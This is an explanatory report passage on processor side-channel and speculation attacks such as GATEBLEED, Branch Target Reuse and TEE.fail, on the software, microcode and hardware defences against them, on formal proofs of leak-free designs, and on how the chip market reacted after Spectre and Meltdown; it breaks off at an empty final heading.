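Researchers at North Carolina State University described GATEBLEED, a side channel in hardware that runs AI models. It doesn't need speculation. Since the fourth generation of the Xeon Scalable line, Intel's server processors have included a unit called AMX, which speeds up the arithmetic in AI models. The chip saves energy by powering down parts of the unit when they are idle, and powering them back up takes time. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025) reports timing differences of up to 20,000 cycles for a single instruction, about a hundred times the gap between a cache read and a memory read in the earlier example.

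An attacker who runs an ordinary program on the same server can use these delays to learn about an AI model. In tests on one kind of language-model architecture, the researchers could tell with 81% accuracy whether a piece of data had been used to train the model. When the attack labelled something as training data, it was right 89% of the time. In models that send each request to one of several specialised parts, the researchers identified the chosen part every time. They also found more than a dozen places in popular AI software that could leak information this way.

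The 89% figure would fall sharply in a search through data that was mostly not used for training. If half of the test items were training data, the two figures imply that the attack recognised about 71% of the real training items and wrongly accepted about 9% of the others. At those rates, if only 1% of a large collection had been used for training, about one in thirteen of the items the attack picked out would be real training data. That is weak evidence about any single document, but it could still help someone who suspects that a company trained on a whole archive without permission. The researchers themselves raise this legal risk.

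NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* quotes the researchers as saying that a proper repair requires a new hardware design, which takes years to reach new processors. Until then, they say, updates to microcode or the operating system would slow the chip badly or increase its power use.

### Repairs in software

Chipmakers and software developers can respond to a processor flaw by changing software, updating microcode, switching off a feature or designing a new chip. They usually try software first because it is the quickest to distribute.

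On 5 February 2026, Trujillo and Yan told AMD and Intel about their attack, and in March they told the Linux maintainers. AMD engineers wrote a change to Linux dated 2 June, about four months after the first report, and the attack became public on 6 August. Owners then still had to install the change. AMD's bulletin named no patch or kernel version, so an administrator who read only the bulletin couldn't easily check whether a machine had the repair.

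A public repair can also reveal the attack. OpenNET dates the Linux change for Branch Target Reuse to early July, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64507* (2026) shows that the Linux project published a vulnerability record on 25 July. The description of the change, which Rapid7 reproduces, says that new code can "reuse a branch prediction left behind by the old one". Anyone who read it had the central idea about two months before VUSec announced the attack on 29 September. If AI is especially good at working backwards from patches, as Childs argues, this interval will become more dangerous.

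Some software repairs prove incomplete. Researchers disclosed a Spectre variant called Branch History Injection in March 2022, and Linux added further defences in April 2024 after VUSec found another way to exploit it. Larabel (2024), in *Linux Kernel Patched For Branch History Injection "BHI" Intel CPU Vulnerability*, notes that these defences worked together with updated microcode. *SpecIBT* (2026), a paper on proving such defences correct, attributes their repeated failures to coding mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, and overly optimistic assumptions about attackers.

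Some repairs slow a computer much more than others. The repair for VMScape has very little effect on speed in common use, because the host clears the predictor only when it takes over from a virtual machine. Compiler changes are more of a burden, because they add protective instructions throughout a program and developers must rebuild every program they want to protect. One recent compiler defence for ARM processors slowed a standard set of test programs by 3.85% on average and real applications by about 3% to 8%. The most thorough repairs can hurt performance too much to be practical. Trujillo and Yan considered wiping AMD's predictor on every entry to the kernel, which would greatly slow the system, and blocking interrupts whenever the kernel is running, which would make the whole system less responsive.

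Small slowdowns also add up. Five defences that each lengthen a program's running time by 4% would together lengthen it by about 22%, if their effects multiply. After 2018, some customers bought more machines to make up for lost performance.

### Microcode updates

A microcode update can have little effect on a chip's speed. When ETH Zurich published Branch Privilege Injection in May 2025, Intel released an update and said that results on standard benchmarks stayed within normal run-to-run variation (Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025)). Intel made this measurement itself, and an average over standard benchmarks can hide a larger slowdown in a particular program.

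Chipmakers still release such updates regularly. Intel (2026) published one in August for a medium-severity flaw in which some processors pass on incorrect data during work they later discard.

Microcode updates reach users more slowly than ordinary software patches. Intel tells users to get them in new firmware from their computer's manufacturer, so they can be delayed in the same way as the EDK II repair. Linux users can often get them sooner because Intel also publishes the microcode directly, but only for processors it currently supports.

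Microcode can be faulty too. The attack described by grsecurity exploited a mistake in the microcode of two recent Intel designs. The command for clearing the branch predictor left some of the predictor's contents in place, so programs that relied on the command had less protection than their developers thought. Linux's repair for Branch Target Reuse uses the same command, so it also depends on the microcode being correct.

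### Switching features off

If a maker can't repair a feature, it can disable it, as Intel did with TSX in 2014. The change can take effect as soon as the owner installs an update or changes a setting and restarts the machine. The owner then loses whatever benefit the feature provided. Disabling TSX makes almost no difference to a program that never used it, but keeping every part of an AI accelerator powered up to stop GATEBLEED would waste energy all the time.

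Switching off speculation altogether would slow processors far too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program needs 1,000 cycles of useful work and comes to five forks, each depending on a value that takes 200 cycles to arrive. If the processor guesses correctly every time and always has other work to do while it waits, it finishes in about 1,000 cycles. If it stops at each fork until the value arrives, it takes 2,000 cycles, twice as long. Makers therefore restrict only particular kinds of guessing, which is why attackers keep finding kinds they missed.

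### New silicon

Only a new design removes a flaw from the silicon, and corrected chips reach users slowly. Suppose that a maker starts selling corrected chips three years after it learns of a flaw, and that a cloud company then replaces a fifth of its servers each year. Half the company's servers will have the correction five and a half years after the maker learned of the flaw, and all of them will have it after eight. Until then, the company will need software or microcode defences.

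Defences built into new chips may also fail. The MIT team defeated a protection that Intel had built into its newer processors, as well as the software defence for older ones. Branch Privilege Injection got around another hardware defence, which Intel then had to strengthen with microcode. But newer Intel chips have an instruction that appears to help against the MIT attack, so new hardware can give software developers better defences even when it doesn't remove the underlying flaw.

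### Faults that makers leave alone

Makers never correct some faults in chips they have already sold. In November 2026 Intel documented one in Hyper-Threading, its technology for running two streams of instructions, called threads, on one processor core. Under certain conditions one thread can delay the other, and system software may then behave unexpectedly. Sozinov reports in *Intel finds Hyper-Threading bug affecting multiple Core CPU generations* that the fault affects the Alder Lake, Raptor Lake and Meteor Lake families and some newer chips. Intel marks it "No Fix" but says a computer's firmware may be able to reduce the effect.

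Intel has not described this as a security flaw, and nothing in its description suggests that one thread can read the other's data. The two threads share much of the core, so some delay is normal even without the fault. Intel has not said how often the fault occurs or how long the delays last, and most users may never notice it.

Leaving such a fault alone can be sensible. Changing the circuits would not fix chips already in use, and a workaround might slow every machine to prevent something that rarely happens, or introduce a new fault.

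Makers apply similar reasoning to minor security flaws. Cybersecurity Help's *Two transient execution vulnerabilities in AMD processors* (2025) lists two low-severity leaks with no patch available, one of them the identification-number leak that Revizor found. Leaving a flaw unpatched is harder to defend when the flaw is serious but the processor is old. If the maker no longer supports a chip, its owner may get no microcode fix for a newly discovered flaw and have to rely on software defences or buy a replacement.

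## Which chip designs would resist speculation attacks

A buyer looking for secure hardware in 2026 can get a phone that catches memory errors, a cloud server with encrypted memory, or a server that no other customer uses. None of these has a processor immune to Spectre. Some designs address speculation itself, but all except the simplest processors are still research prototypes.

### Processors that guess less

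Many small processors run instructions in order. They may still predict which way a branch will go, but they get only a few instructions ahead and usually discard them before any has read memory, leaving no trace that an attacker could detect by timing. The Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, has ARM cores of this kind and was not affected by Spectre or Meltdown, as its makers told customers in January 2018. The Raspberry Pi 4 has a faster, out-of-order processor, which is vulnerable to Spectre.

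In-order cores are slower, and although a server could make up some of the difference by having more of them, a task that can't be divided would still run slowly. In-order processors therefore suit controllers, sensors and security chips better than cloud servers. They also don't prevent Rowhammer or ordinary cache side-channel attacks. The instruction set doesn't determine whether a chip is vulnerable to speculation attacks, so a buyer has to check how the particular chip works. The three RISC-V processors found vulnerable in August were fast designs that run instructions out of order.

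### Hiding or delaying speculative work

InvisiSpec, a 2018 design by Mengjia Yan and colleagues, lets the processor guess but puts data from speculative reads in a separate buffer, moving it to the cache only if the guess proves right. In the earlier example, neither Left nor Right would be in the cache after a wrong guess, so the attacker's two reads would take equally long.

*Speculative Interference Attacks* (2020) shows, however, that hiding the data is not enough, because discarded work can still compete with earlier, legitimate instructions for parts of the processor. If the amount of competition depends on a secret, so does when the legitimate instructions run, and their reads leave a trace that InvisiSpec doesn't hide.

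Two later designs stop the secret before it reaches an instruction that could reveal it. Non-speculative Data Access (NDA) lets a speculative read go ahead but withholds the value from all other instructions until the guess is confirmed. Speculative Taint Tracking (STT) marks the value and everything calculated from it as tainted, and blocks only the instructions that could reveal a tainted value. Under STT, the processor could add 1 to the secret bit, for instance, but could not use it to choose between Left and Right.

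STT should be faster because it blocks less. Early estimates from software simulators were encouraging, putting the loss for such designs at 8.4% to 10.7% of the instructions completed per cycle. Kvalsvik (2025), in *ShadowBinding*, tested this by building both designs in RTL on the Berkeley Out-of-Order Machine (BOOM), an open RISC-V processor that can run Linux. *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026) describes BOOM as the product of more than ten years' work.

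On the fastest version of BOOM, performance fell by 35% with STT as first proposed, 27% with an improved version, and 22% with NDA. Programs therefore take about 53% longer to run with the original STT and about 27% longer with NDA. STT did worse because it has to work out, within one cycle, which of several instructions depend on one another's tainted values, and this lowers the clock speed of the whole chip. Simulators that count only cycles don't measure this slowdown.

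The loss was greater on faster versions of BOOM. Kvalsvik estimates that a modern Intel core would lose about 34% of its performance with NDA even if this trend continued at only half the rate. The estimate is extrapolated from a few much slower cores, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it gives chip makers a good reason to hesitate before adopting NDA.

Neither design protects secrets that were already in the processor's registers when the guess began. Kvalsvik's versions cover wrong guesses about which branch a program will take and reads that overtake earlier writes, but not Meltdown.

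Software can reduce the slowdown from such protection by marking where it is needed. *dfence* (2026) adds an instruction that software can place at risky points to hold back speculation. It slowed programs by less than 1% on average on Proteus, a research processor, but given Kvalsvik's results, the slowdown may exceed 1% on a large core. The instruction protects against several Spectre variants, but not those that train the processor to jump to the wrong place, such as Branch Target Reuse. Developers would also have to rebuild their software to use it.

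### Switching defences on during an attack

*EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022) proposes leaving defences that slow the processor off until it detects an attack. A small circuit counts events such as discarded work and computes a weighted sum of 145 signals. If the sum passes a threshold, the processor turns on InvisiSpec or puts barriers after forks. The researchers trained the detector partly on artificial attack data from a second neural network, which was trained to produce examples that were hard to classify.

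In simulation, this reduced the overhead of InvisiSpec from 27% to 1.26% and that of the barriers from 74% to about 3.5%. The researchers report about four false alarms per million instructions and say each alarm kept the defence on for a million instructions, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If the false alarms were evenly spread, the defence would almost never be off. They also tested a period of 10,000 instructions, which fits much better. The defence would then be on about 4% of the time, and 4% of 74% is about 3%.

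The researchers also tested the detector on attacks they had left out of its training. It recognised several, including Medusa, at least 95% of the time, but three others leaked data before it reacted. After they added examples of those three to the training data, the detector caught each about 99% of the time. A chip maker could send customers such improvements the way it sends microcode updates.

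A detector like this would be most useful if attackers mostly reused known attacks. If AI starts finding new kinds of leak, the detector could perform as poorly against the first attacks as it did in those three tests. An attacker who owns the same chip could also try variations in private until one evades detection. No processor on sale is known to include EVAX.

### Keeping customers apart

Nearly all speculation attacks need the attacker and victim to share a machine, so a cloud customer can avoid most of them by renting a whole server, which Amazon and other large providers offer. This protects the customer from other customers even if the processor has undiscovered flaws, so it is the most dependable option on sale if AI is about to expose many more. But a customer who needs eight cores may have to pay for 64.

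A cheaper arrangement is to give each customer whole cores. The two threads of a core share its caches, buffers and branch predictor, so giving them to different customers is risky. Since 2021 Linux has been able to schedule work so that only programs in the same trusted group share a core at the same time. Some capacity is wasted when a customer has only enough work for one thread. Customers on different cores still share the main memory and usually the largest cache. In 2020 the paper "CrossTalk" showed that some Intel processors could leak data from one core to another.

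When a core passes from one customer to the next, the system can also clear whatever the first one left behind. The share of processor time this uses depends almost entirely on how often it happens. Suppose clearing and refilling a core takes 20,000 cycles (an invented figure) on a processor that runs at 3 billion cycles a second. Doing this 100 times a second would use less than 0.1% of the processor's time, but doing it 50,000 times a second would use a third. That is why the repair for VMScape slows the processor only slightly, while clearing the predictor on every entry to the kernel would slow it much more.

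Clearing only works on components that somebody knows to clear. AMD's first Zen processors had been in use for years before TREVEX found that they kept remnants of old divisions, and until then no operating system had a reason to erase those remnants.

None of these arrangements helps when the attacker and victim are inside the same program. A browser running a malicious page is as exposed on a dedicated server as on a shared one. The remedy is to run different websites in separate processes, as Mozilla is doing with Firefox.

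### Memory protection

Two of the best-known secure hardware technologies are mainly meant to stop memory errors rather than speculation attacks. In a memory error, a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using, or uses memory after giving it up. Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026) links such errors to 70% of cyberattacks. That figure probably comes from counts by Microsoft and Google, which found that memory errors made up about 70% of the serious flaws in some of their software. The share of attacks that use memory errors may be different.

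On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number that gives a location in memory, and a faulty program can calculate a pointer to any location. CHERI, which researchers at Cambridge and SRI International developed, adds to each pointer the limits of the memory it may reach. The processor checks each use against those limits, and software can't forge a pointer or widen its limits. In the EDK II flaw that Google and Anthropic found, incoming data overran the space meant for it. A CHERI processor would have halted the program at that point, so an attacker could have crashed the machine but probably not taken it over.

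The extra information roughly doubles the size of each pointer, and developers have to rebuild their software and sometimes change it. Hardware is also scarce. Arm built a fast prototype, Morello, for researchers but did not turn it into a product. ICENI, the first chip for CHERIoT, a version for small devices, came back from the factory in early 2026. lowRISC, a project partner, had predicted a commercial chip in the second half of 2025. ICENI runs at up to 250 MHz, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), whose author co-founded the company that makes the chip. By September 2026 that company was raising money to increase production. According to CHERIoT (2025), the design suits roughly the same range of processors as Arm's microcontrollers, so it can't replace a server processor.

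Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced in September 2025 with the iPhone 17, is much easier to buy. The processor gives each small block of memory a hidden tag, and a pointer must carry the same tag to use the block. If a program runs past the end of its block or uses memory it has already freed, the tags usually differ and the processor stops it. Each tag has only four bits, so an attacker's guess is right about once in 16 tries, and each wrong guess crashes the program. CHERI checks exact limits and doesn't rely on chance in this way.

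CHERI may help a little against speculation attacks, although these attacks can leak data even from programs without memory errors. If the processor checks a pointer's limits before it sends a speculative read to memory, the simplest Spectre attacks can't reach beyond those limits. But an attacker who misleads the branch predictor may be able to make the program use a different, valid pointer to the secret. The simple core in ICENI avoids most of these problems because it hardly speculates, not because of CHERI.

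Speculation can also weaken memory protection that relies on hidden tags. In 2024, researchers used an attack called TikTag to learn the tags in Arm's version, which an attacker would otherwise have to guess. Apple designed its version to keep speculation from revealing tags.

So far, AI has found far more flaws in software than in chips. If buyers respond by asking for safer hardware, the sensible purchase is memory protection, and makers could meet all of that demand without changing how their processors speculate.

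### Confidential computing

A cloud provider can normally read everything on its servers, and customers rely on contracts, law and the provider's reputation to prevent abuse. Confidential computing is meant to remove the need to rely on these safeguards. The processor encrypts a customer's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, and blocks even the host system from reading it. The processor also provides attestation, a signed statement that the customer's software is running inside a genuine protected area. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV, and the large cloud companies rent servers that have them.

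Customers who buy this protection depend more on the chip than ordinary customers do. A flaw that lets the host read a virtual machine removes the protection they paid for, but it barely matters on an ordinary server, where the host could read the virtual machine anyway. The attacker is also much more powerful, since an operator controls the operating system, can interrupt the victim at any moment, and has as much time as it likes. *SKYFALL* needed privileged access, which would seriously limit most attacks, but a malicious operator already has it.

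Three attacks published in 2025 showed that an operator could also attack through the memory modules, in each case by placing a small circuit board between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Reported cost | Affected systems | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Theft of attestation keys |
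| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Theft of attestation and signing keys |

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the Battering RAM attack with the University of Birmingham, says maintenance staff could carry it out without leaving a trace. WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the stolen keys let anyone pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code unprotected. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this to newer machines. It says that earlier work had put the price of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, but that hobbyists could build the TEE.fail equipment from second-hand parts. The attack also got past the attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing, so a customer could believe that an AI workload was running on a protected machine when it was not.

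The attacks work because these servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled result. Someone watching the connection can't read the data directly but can recognise when a value repeats. Intel's older version of SGX for personal computers changed the result with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, according to Chuang and colleagues. Intel gave up that protection to reach a terabyte on servers, and has indicated that no microcode update can bring it back. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic.

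Neither Intel nor AMD accepts responsibility for the problem. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a mitigation for the same reason. Both companies state this limit in their technical documents, but some customers bought the technology because they didn't want to trust whoever runs the server. Several of these customers now check that a machine is in a known, secure data centre, which means they have to trust the operator again.

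These attacks don't exploit speculation, so a processor that never speculated would still be vulnerable to them. Confidential computing still helps against an operator's software, and against a dishonest employee who can log in but can't open the server.

### Proving that a design does not leak

All the tools described earlier search for a leak, and a failed search never shows that there isn't one. A proof can. In the earlier notation, a fuzzer looks for one program *p* and two inputs, *a* and *b*, that break the contract. A proof shows that for every program and every pair of inputs,

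if C(p, a) = C(p, b), then H(p, a) = H(p, b).

One way to prove this is to take two copies of the processor's RTL, give them the same program but different secrets, and show that an observer could never tell them apart. A program called a model checker does this by looking for facts that are true at the start and stay true after every possible step. The main obstacle is the number of possible states. BOOM has more than 500,000 bits of internal state, according to *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023), and each extra bit doubles the number of states the processor could in principle be in.

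Dong, Wang and colleagues, in *Interplay of Efficient Model Checking and Secure Processor Design*, noticed that most of a model checker's work involves facts unrelated to secrets. In one trial, more than 70% of the facts involved were about whether the processor worked correctly. They therefore replaced many of BOOM's components with black boxes. A black box may do anything, as long as two copies that have received the same inputs so far give the same output. The security proof often requires only this property, which is much easier to check.

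They then added a defence similar to NDA, which holds back all speculative data, and proved that it keeps secrets in memory from leaking through speculation. The proof worked even on MegaBOOM, the largest version of BOOM, and took 2 hours and 51 minutes on a desktop processor. MegaBOOM appears to be the largest processor for which anyone has published such a proof without adding assumptions by hand. Earlier tools either handled only simpler processors or needed many such assumptions.

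The proof covers the processor core but not the memory system around it, and it applies to a defence that probably slows the chip a lot. A faster defence, modelled on STT, was much harder to prove safe because its security depends on tracking every tainted value correctly. Dong and colleagues proved it safe only on a tiny version of BOOM that tracks just four instructions at a time. Even that proof took 12.5 hours and required extra assumptions. For now, a chip maker who wants a proof may have to accept a slower chip.

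MegaBOOM is also far less capable than a commercial server processor. A version of BOOM in a 16-nanometre process runs at about 1 GHz, and Kvalsvik's fastest version completed 1.27 instructions per cycle, compared with 2.03 for a recent Intel core. If the Intel core runs at 5 GHz, it completes roughly eight times as many instructions per second as BOOM would at 1 GHz. The proof took about three to eight times as long with each step up in BOOM's size, so a proof for a processor several steps larger could take weeks or months unless the method improves.

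*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) proves much more about a much smaller processor, which runs a minimal set of instructions in order and has branch prediction. The paper proves that the processor gives correct results and that its cycle-by-cycle timing reveals only what the contract allows. It then checks an encryption program against the contract and combines the two results into one proof that covers both hardware and software. This proof rules out timing leaks that nobody has thought of yet, which testing cannot do. It doesn't cover power consumption, physical access or processors that run several threads.

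A proof's value also depends on its contract. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) describes a partly automatic way to derive contracts from RTL, but only for leaks that don't involve speculation. A proof about RTL doesn't cover physical effects such as Rowhammer.

### Are AI-written proofs making this cheaper?

Writing such proofs by hand takes rare expertise and a lot of time, so the work suits AI. Formal proofs written by AI also avoid the false alarms that are a problem when AI looks for new attacks, because a small, trusted program checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow. The model can therefore be wrong many times with little harm.

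In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, Lee and Kang (2026) designed a processor and wrote the initial statements to be proved, and Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proofs. The result holds for any number of cores and any program. One agent also found a mistake in the researchers' description of how the processor should behave and correctly suggested a fix. In another case, an agent modelled a type of memory operation wrongly, and the researchers had to point it towards a better approach.

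The proof shows that the processor computes the right results, but not that it keeps data secret. The proof also does not cover caches, and the design lacks some features of fast processors, including the ability to start several instructions at once.

*SLED-IFV* (2026) addresses security more directly. It uses a language model to split up a proof about where secret information can flow in a circuit, and a conventional solver to check each part. The model therefore can't make the system accept a false proof. The system could still prove the wrong thing if people give it a poor contract, and people still have to check the contract themselves.

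These projects suggest that AI is probably reducing the labour in hardware proofs, but Lee and Kang don't report how long the work would have taken without the agents, so the size of the saving is unknown. AI could help defenders more than attackers, because a proof requires the RTL, which chipmakers have and outsiders don't. But nobody appears to have published a proof, with or without AI, that a commercial server processor is free of speculation leaks.

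### Designs that anyone can inspect

Customers can't check a proof about secret RTL. Open designs avoid this problem, but most of those on sale are small. OpenTitan is an open design for a security chip that checks a computer's firmware when it starts, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton began making production chips from it in 2025. bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* describes a mostly open chip for uses that need high assurance. Such chips can protect keys and start-up code, but they don't replace the main processor, where most speculation attacks take place.

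The main advantage of an open design is that outsiders can run their own proofs and AI tools on the RTL without asking the maker's permission. Attackers can do the same, so publishing a design helps most when its maker can fix the flaws people find. Openness doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked for flaws, or that the chip matches the published design. T-Head's chip, for example, did not match its published source code.

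### Options and threats

The table compares the protection each option offers against four threats. "Within one program" refers to cases such as a malicious web page reading another page's data in the same browser process.

| Option | Speculation attack by another customer | Speculation attack within one program | Software memory errors | Operator who can open the server | On sale in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
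| Simple in-order processor | Stops most | Stops most | No help | No help | Yes, mostly in small devices |
| InvisiSpec | Stops some | Stops some | No help | No help | No |
| STT or NDA | Stops most Spectre attacks | Stops most Spectre attacks | No help | No help | No |
| EVAX | Stops those it recognises in time | Stops those it recognises in time | No help | No help | No |
| Dedicated server | Stops it | No help | No help | No help | Yes |
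| One customer per core, with clearing | Stops most known attacks | No help | No help | No help | Yes |
| CHERI | Little help | Some help | Stops most | No help | Barely; first chips for small devices |
| Memory Integrity Enforcement | No help | No help | Stops many | No help | Yes, from Apple |
| Confidential computing | No help | No help | No help | Defeated by the 2025 attacks | Yes |
| Large core with a proven defence | Stops what the contract covers | Stops what the contract covers | No help | No help | No |

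## How buyers reacted after Spectre and Meltdown

The fifth premise is that buyers would notice new flaws and pay for more secure hardware. The closest test of this came in 2018, when news organisations around the world covered Spectre and Meltdown. The flaws were in nearly every computer, and the first fixes slowed machines down. Intel still had the best year in its history, which suggests that publicity about silicon flaws is not enough to change what people buy.

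### Share prices

In early January 2018, many investors thought the problem was Intel's alone. AMD said the flaw did not affect its processors, and its shares rose more than 7% before the market opened, according to HotHardware's *AMD Shares Surge Following Disclosure Of Potentially Devastating Intel Chip Flaw*. Intel's shares fell about 5% over 3 and 4 January, according to Varma's *Why Intel investors should subscribe to the Linux Kernel Mailing List*. AMD had called its risk from one variant of Spectre "near zero", but on 11 January it acknowledged that its chips were susceptible to both variants. Its shares then fell by as much as 4%, according to Fortune's *AMD Chips Vulnerable to Both Variants of Spectre Security Flaw* (2018).

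The simplest explanation is that investors expected customers to move from Intel to AMD, and thought this less likely once they learned that AMD had a problem too.

Intel had about 4.7 billion shares, worth roughly $45 each, so a 5% fall wiped out about $10 billion, but the price soon stabilised. Bruegel's *No Financial Meltdown* (2018) contrasts this with Volkswagen, which lost almost 40% of its value within a week in the 2015 diesel scandal. The comparison is not quite fair, because Volkswagen had deliberately cheated on emissions tests and its investors had to worry about large fines. Bruegel accepts that the two cases have more differences than similarities, but still worries that Intel would not bear the full cost of its flaws. Microsoft and other software companies had to write the patches, and customers had to test and install them.

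These are raw price changes. A formal event study would subtract the change expected in Intel's share price given how the rest of the market moved. The timing is also unclear because, as Varma points out, a change to Linux had hinted at the flaw several days before the news broke.

### Sales and market share

Intel (2019) reported revenue of $70.8 billion for 2018, up 13% on 2017. Revenue from its data centre group, which sells server processors, grew by 21% to $23.0 billion. On the *INTC Q4 2018 Earnings Call*, the company credited this growth to strong demand from cloud companies and a growing share of sales to communications providers.

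The group's one weak spot was its sales to businesses other than cloud companies. These fell by 5% in the last quarter of 2018, while sales to cloud companies grew by 24%. Some of those businesses may have been avoiding Intel, but they may also have been moving their work to the cloud, where it would probably still have run on Intel processors. In April, Intel (2019) reported flat revenue for the first quarter and cut its forecast for the year from $71.5 billion to $69.0 billion. The flaws were probably not the main cause, because this slowdown came 15 months after their disclosure.

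AMD did gain customers. Tom's Hardware gives its share of the processors sold, as estimated by the analysts Mercury Research.

| AMD's share of units sold | End of 2017 | End of 2018 | End of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 0.8% | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Desktop computers | 12.0% | 15.8% | 18.3% |

AMD's share of server processors rose by only 2.4 percentage points in 2018, and Spectre and Meltdown probably accounted for much less than that. AMD had returned to the server market with its EPYC processors only in mid-2017, so its share was likely to rise from almost nothing anyway. AMD credited later gains to better performance and lower running costs. Intel was also late with its next manufacturing process and could not make enough chips to meet demand.

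AMD's revenue doesn't help separate these causes, because the company reported server processors together with games console chips. That division's revenue fell by 14% in 2019 because console sales were weak.

Server buyers also move slowly, as ServeTheHome's *AMD EPYC Market Share Gains in 2018 Our Take* stresses, so some may have reacted to the flaws a year or two later. But AMD launched a much stronger server processor in 2019, and after that a delayed reaction is very hard to tell from an ordinary preference for a better chip.

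### What large buyers did

The largest buyers responded mainly by protecting the chips they already had. Fortune (2018) reported that Amazon and Google rushed to patch their data centres. Google's engineers also devised retpoline, a widely used software defence that steers the processor away from one dangerous kind of guess. Cloud companies could keep customers on separate cores or sell them whole servers, and none of these measures required a new chip supplier.

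OpenBSD's developers went further than most by disabling simultaneous multithreading (Intel's Hyper-Threading) by default on Intel processors in June 2018. The immediate reason was TLBleed, an attack in which one thread steals an encryption key from another by timing a component they share. TLBleed doesn't need speculation, but it uses machine learning to interpret the timings. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, accepted that the system could instead keep programs that must be protected from each other on separate cores, but said this was too complicated to be practical at the time.

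This decision made OpenBSD users safer but did not necessarily reduce Intel's sales, because those users had already paid for the feature they could no longer safely use.

Some customers and investors sued. *Intel Pegged with Securities Class Action Over Post-Meltdown, -Spectre Stock Drop* reports that one group of investors alleged Intel had concealed the flaws and the possible slowdown. It also reports that Intel's chief executive sold $24 million of shares and options after Intel learned of the flaws but before the public did. Investors sued AMD as well, Vortez reported. A US federal court dismissed the consolidated consumer case against Intel in 2022, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

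The disclosure changed how Intel worked and what it built, though it had little visible effect on sales. Intel set up a new security group in January 2018, and in February it began offering up to $250,000 for reports of side-channel flaws. Later that year it started selling processors with a hardware fix for Meltdown and a partial hardware defence against Spectre.

### How a flaw can raise its maker's sales

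Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 servers, all fully used, and a fix cuts their capacity by 10%. They now do the work of 9,000. If new servers need the same fix, the company needs 10,000 ÷ 0.9, or about 11,111 servers, to do the same work as before, so it has to buy about 1,111 more.

The effect on one year's orders could be much larger than 11%. If the company normally replaces a fifth of its servers each year, it would have ordered 2,000. Instead, it orders 3,111 in the first year, which is 56% more, and about 2,222 in each later year.

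The maker loses some customers too. If a share *s* of its customers leave and the repair takes a share *L* of capacity, its long-run sales are

(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *L*)

times what they were. Sales therefore fall only if the share of customers who leave is larger than the share of capacity lost. With a 10% slowdown, Intel could lose almost a tenth of its customers and still sell as many processors as before.

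This doesn't mean Intel profited from Spectre. Many servers are idle much of the time and can absorb a slowdown, and a maker may have to cut its prices when its chips get slower. Intel told investors that flaws and their fixes could make its products less competitive and reduce demand. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the $3.9 billion rise in Intel's data centre revenue came from customers replacing lost capacity, and the cloud boom could explain all of it.

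A cloud company may not bear the loss either. If it rents out processors by the hour and a customer's program now takes 11% longer, the customer pays for 11% more hours and may never learn that a processor flaw was the reason.

### Why secure chips sell poorly

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how a market can drive out good products when buyers can't recognise them. His example was second-hand cars, where the seller knows which ones are faulty ("lemons") and the buyer doesn't.

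The same can happen with processors. In an example with invented prices, half of the chips on sale are secure and half are not, and buyers can't tell them apart. A buyer would pay $400 for a chip known to be secure and $300 for an ordinary one. The secure chip costs $360 to make and the ordinary one $280. Since buyers don't know which chip they are getting, they will pay about $350, the average of the two values. At that price the maker of the secure chip loses $10 on each sale and stops making it. Buyers soon realise that only ordinary chips are left, and the price falls to $300. Nobody sells the secure chip, even though buyers would have paid more than it cost to make.

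Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, brought this kind of economic reasoning to computer security in a 2001 paper, *Why Information Security is Hard*. One of his main points was that systems often fail because the people who could protect them aren't the ones harmed by the failure. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (Hastings, 2020) applies both arguments to chips and adds a third obstacle, competition on speed. If one maker adds a defence that slows its processor by 10%, reviewers will measure the slowdown but not the added security, and customers will buy from its rival. Each maker therefore does better by leaving the defence out, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone included it.

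Hastings thinks the events of 2018 support this account. Meltdown affected Intel but not AMD, its main competitor, and buyers learned of the difference from the publicity. Intel therefore had a strong reason to fix its chips, and did so within the year. Spectre affected every major chipmaker, so none of them had the same reason to act, and it remains largely unsolved.

Competition may explain why Intel corrected Meltdown sooner than Spectre, but Meltdown was also far easier to remove from a new design, so Intel would probably have corrected it first even without a competitor. Intel also added a partial hardware defence against Spectre, even though its competitors had the same problem.

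Hastings suggests that an industry body could get makers to act together, as the memory-chip standards body JEDEC did with Rowhammer. JEDEC's members, which include both buyers and makers of memory, agreed on a shared defence. In 2020 Hastings expected this defence to work very well and perhaps end the problem. Attackers have since produced Rowhammer errors reliably in DDR5 memory, so an agreement can get companies to share the cost of a defence but doesn't guarantee that the defence will be good enough.

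Switching suppliers is expensive too. Motherboard makers told Tom's Hardware that Intel was still dominant among office and government buyers in 2019, partly because these buyers would have had to pay to test and approve different machines. If, for example, approving a new processor costs $500,000 and the buyer needs 1,000 computers, the new processor must be worth at least $500 more per computer. That is a lot to expect from protection against an attack that nobody has reported criminals using.

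### What people pay for security

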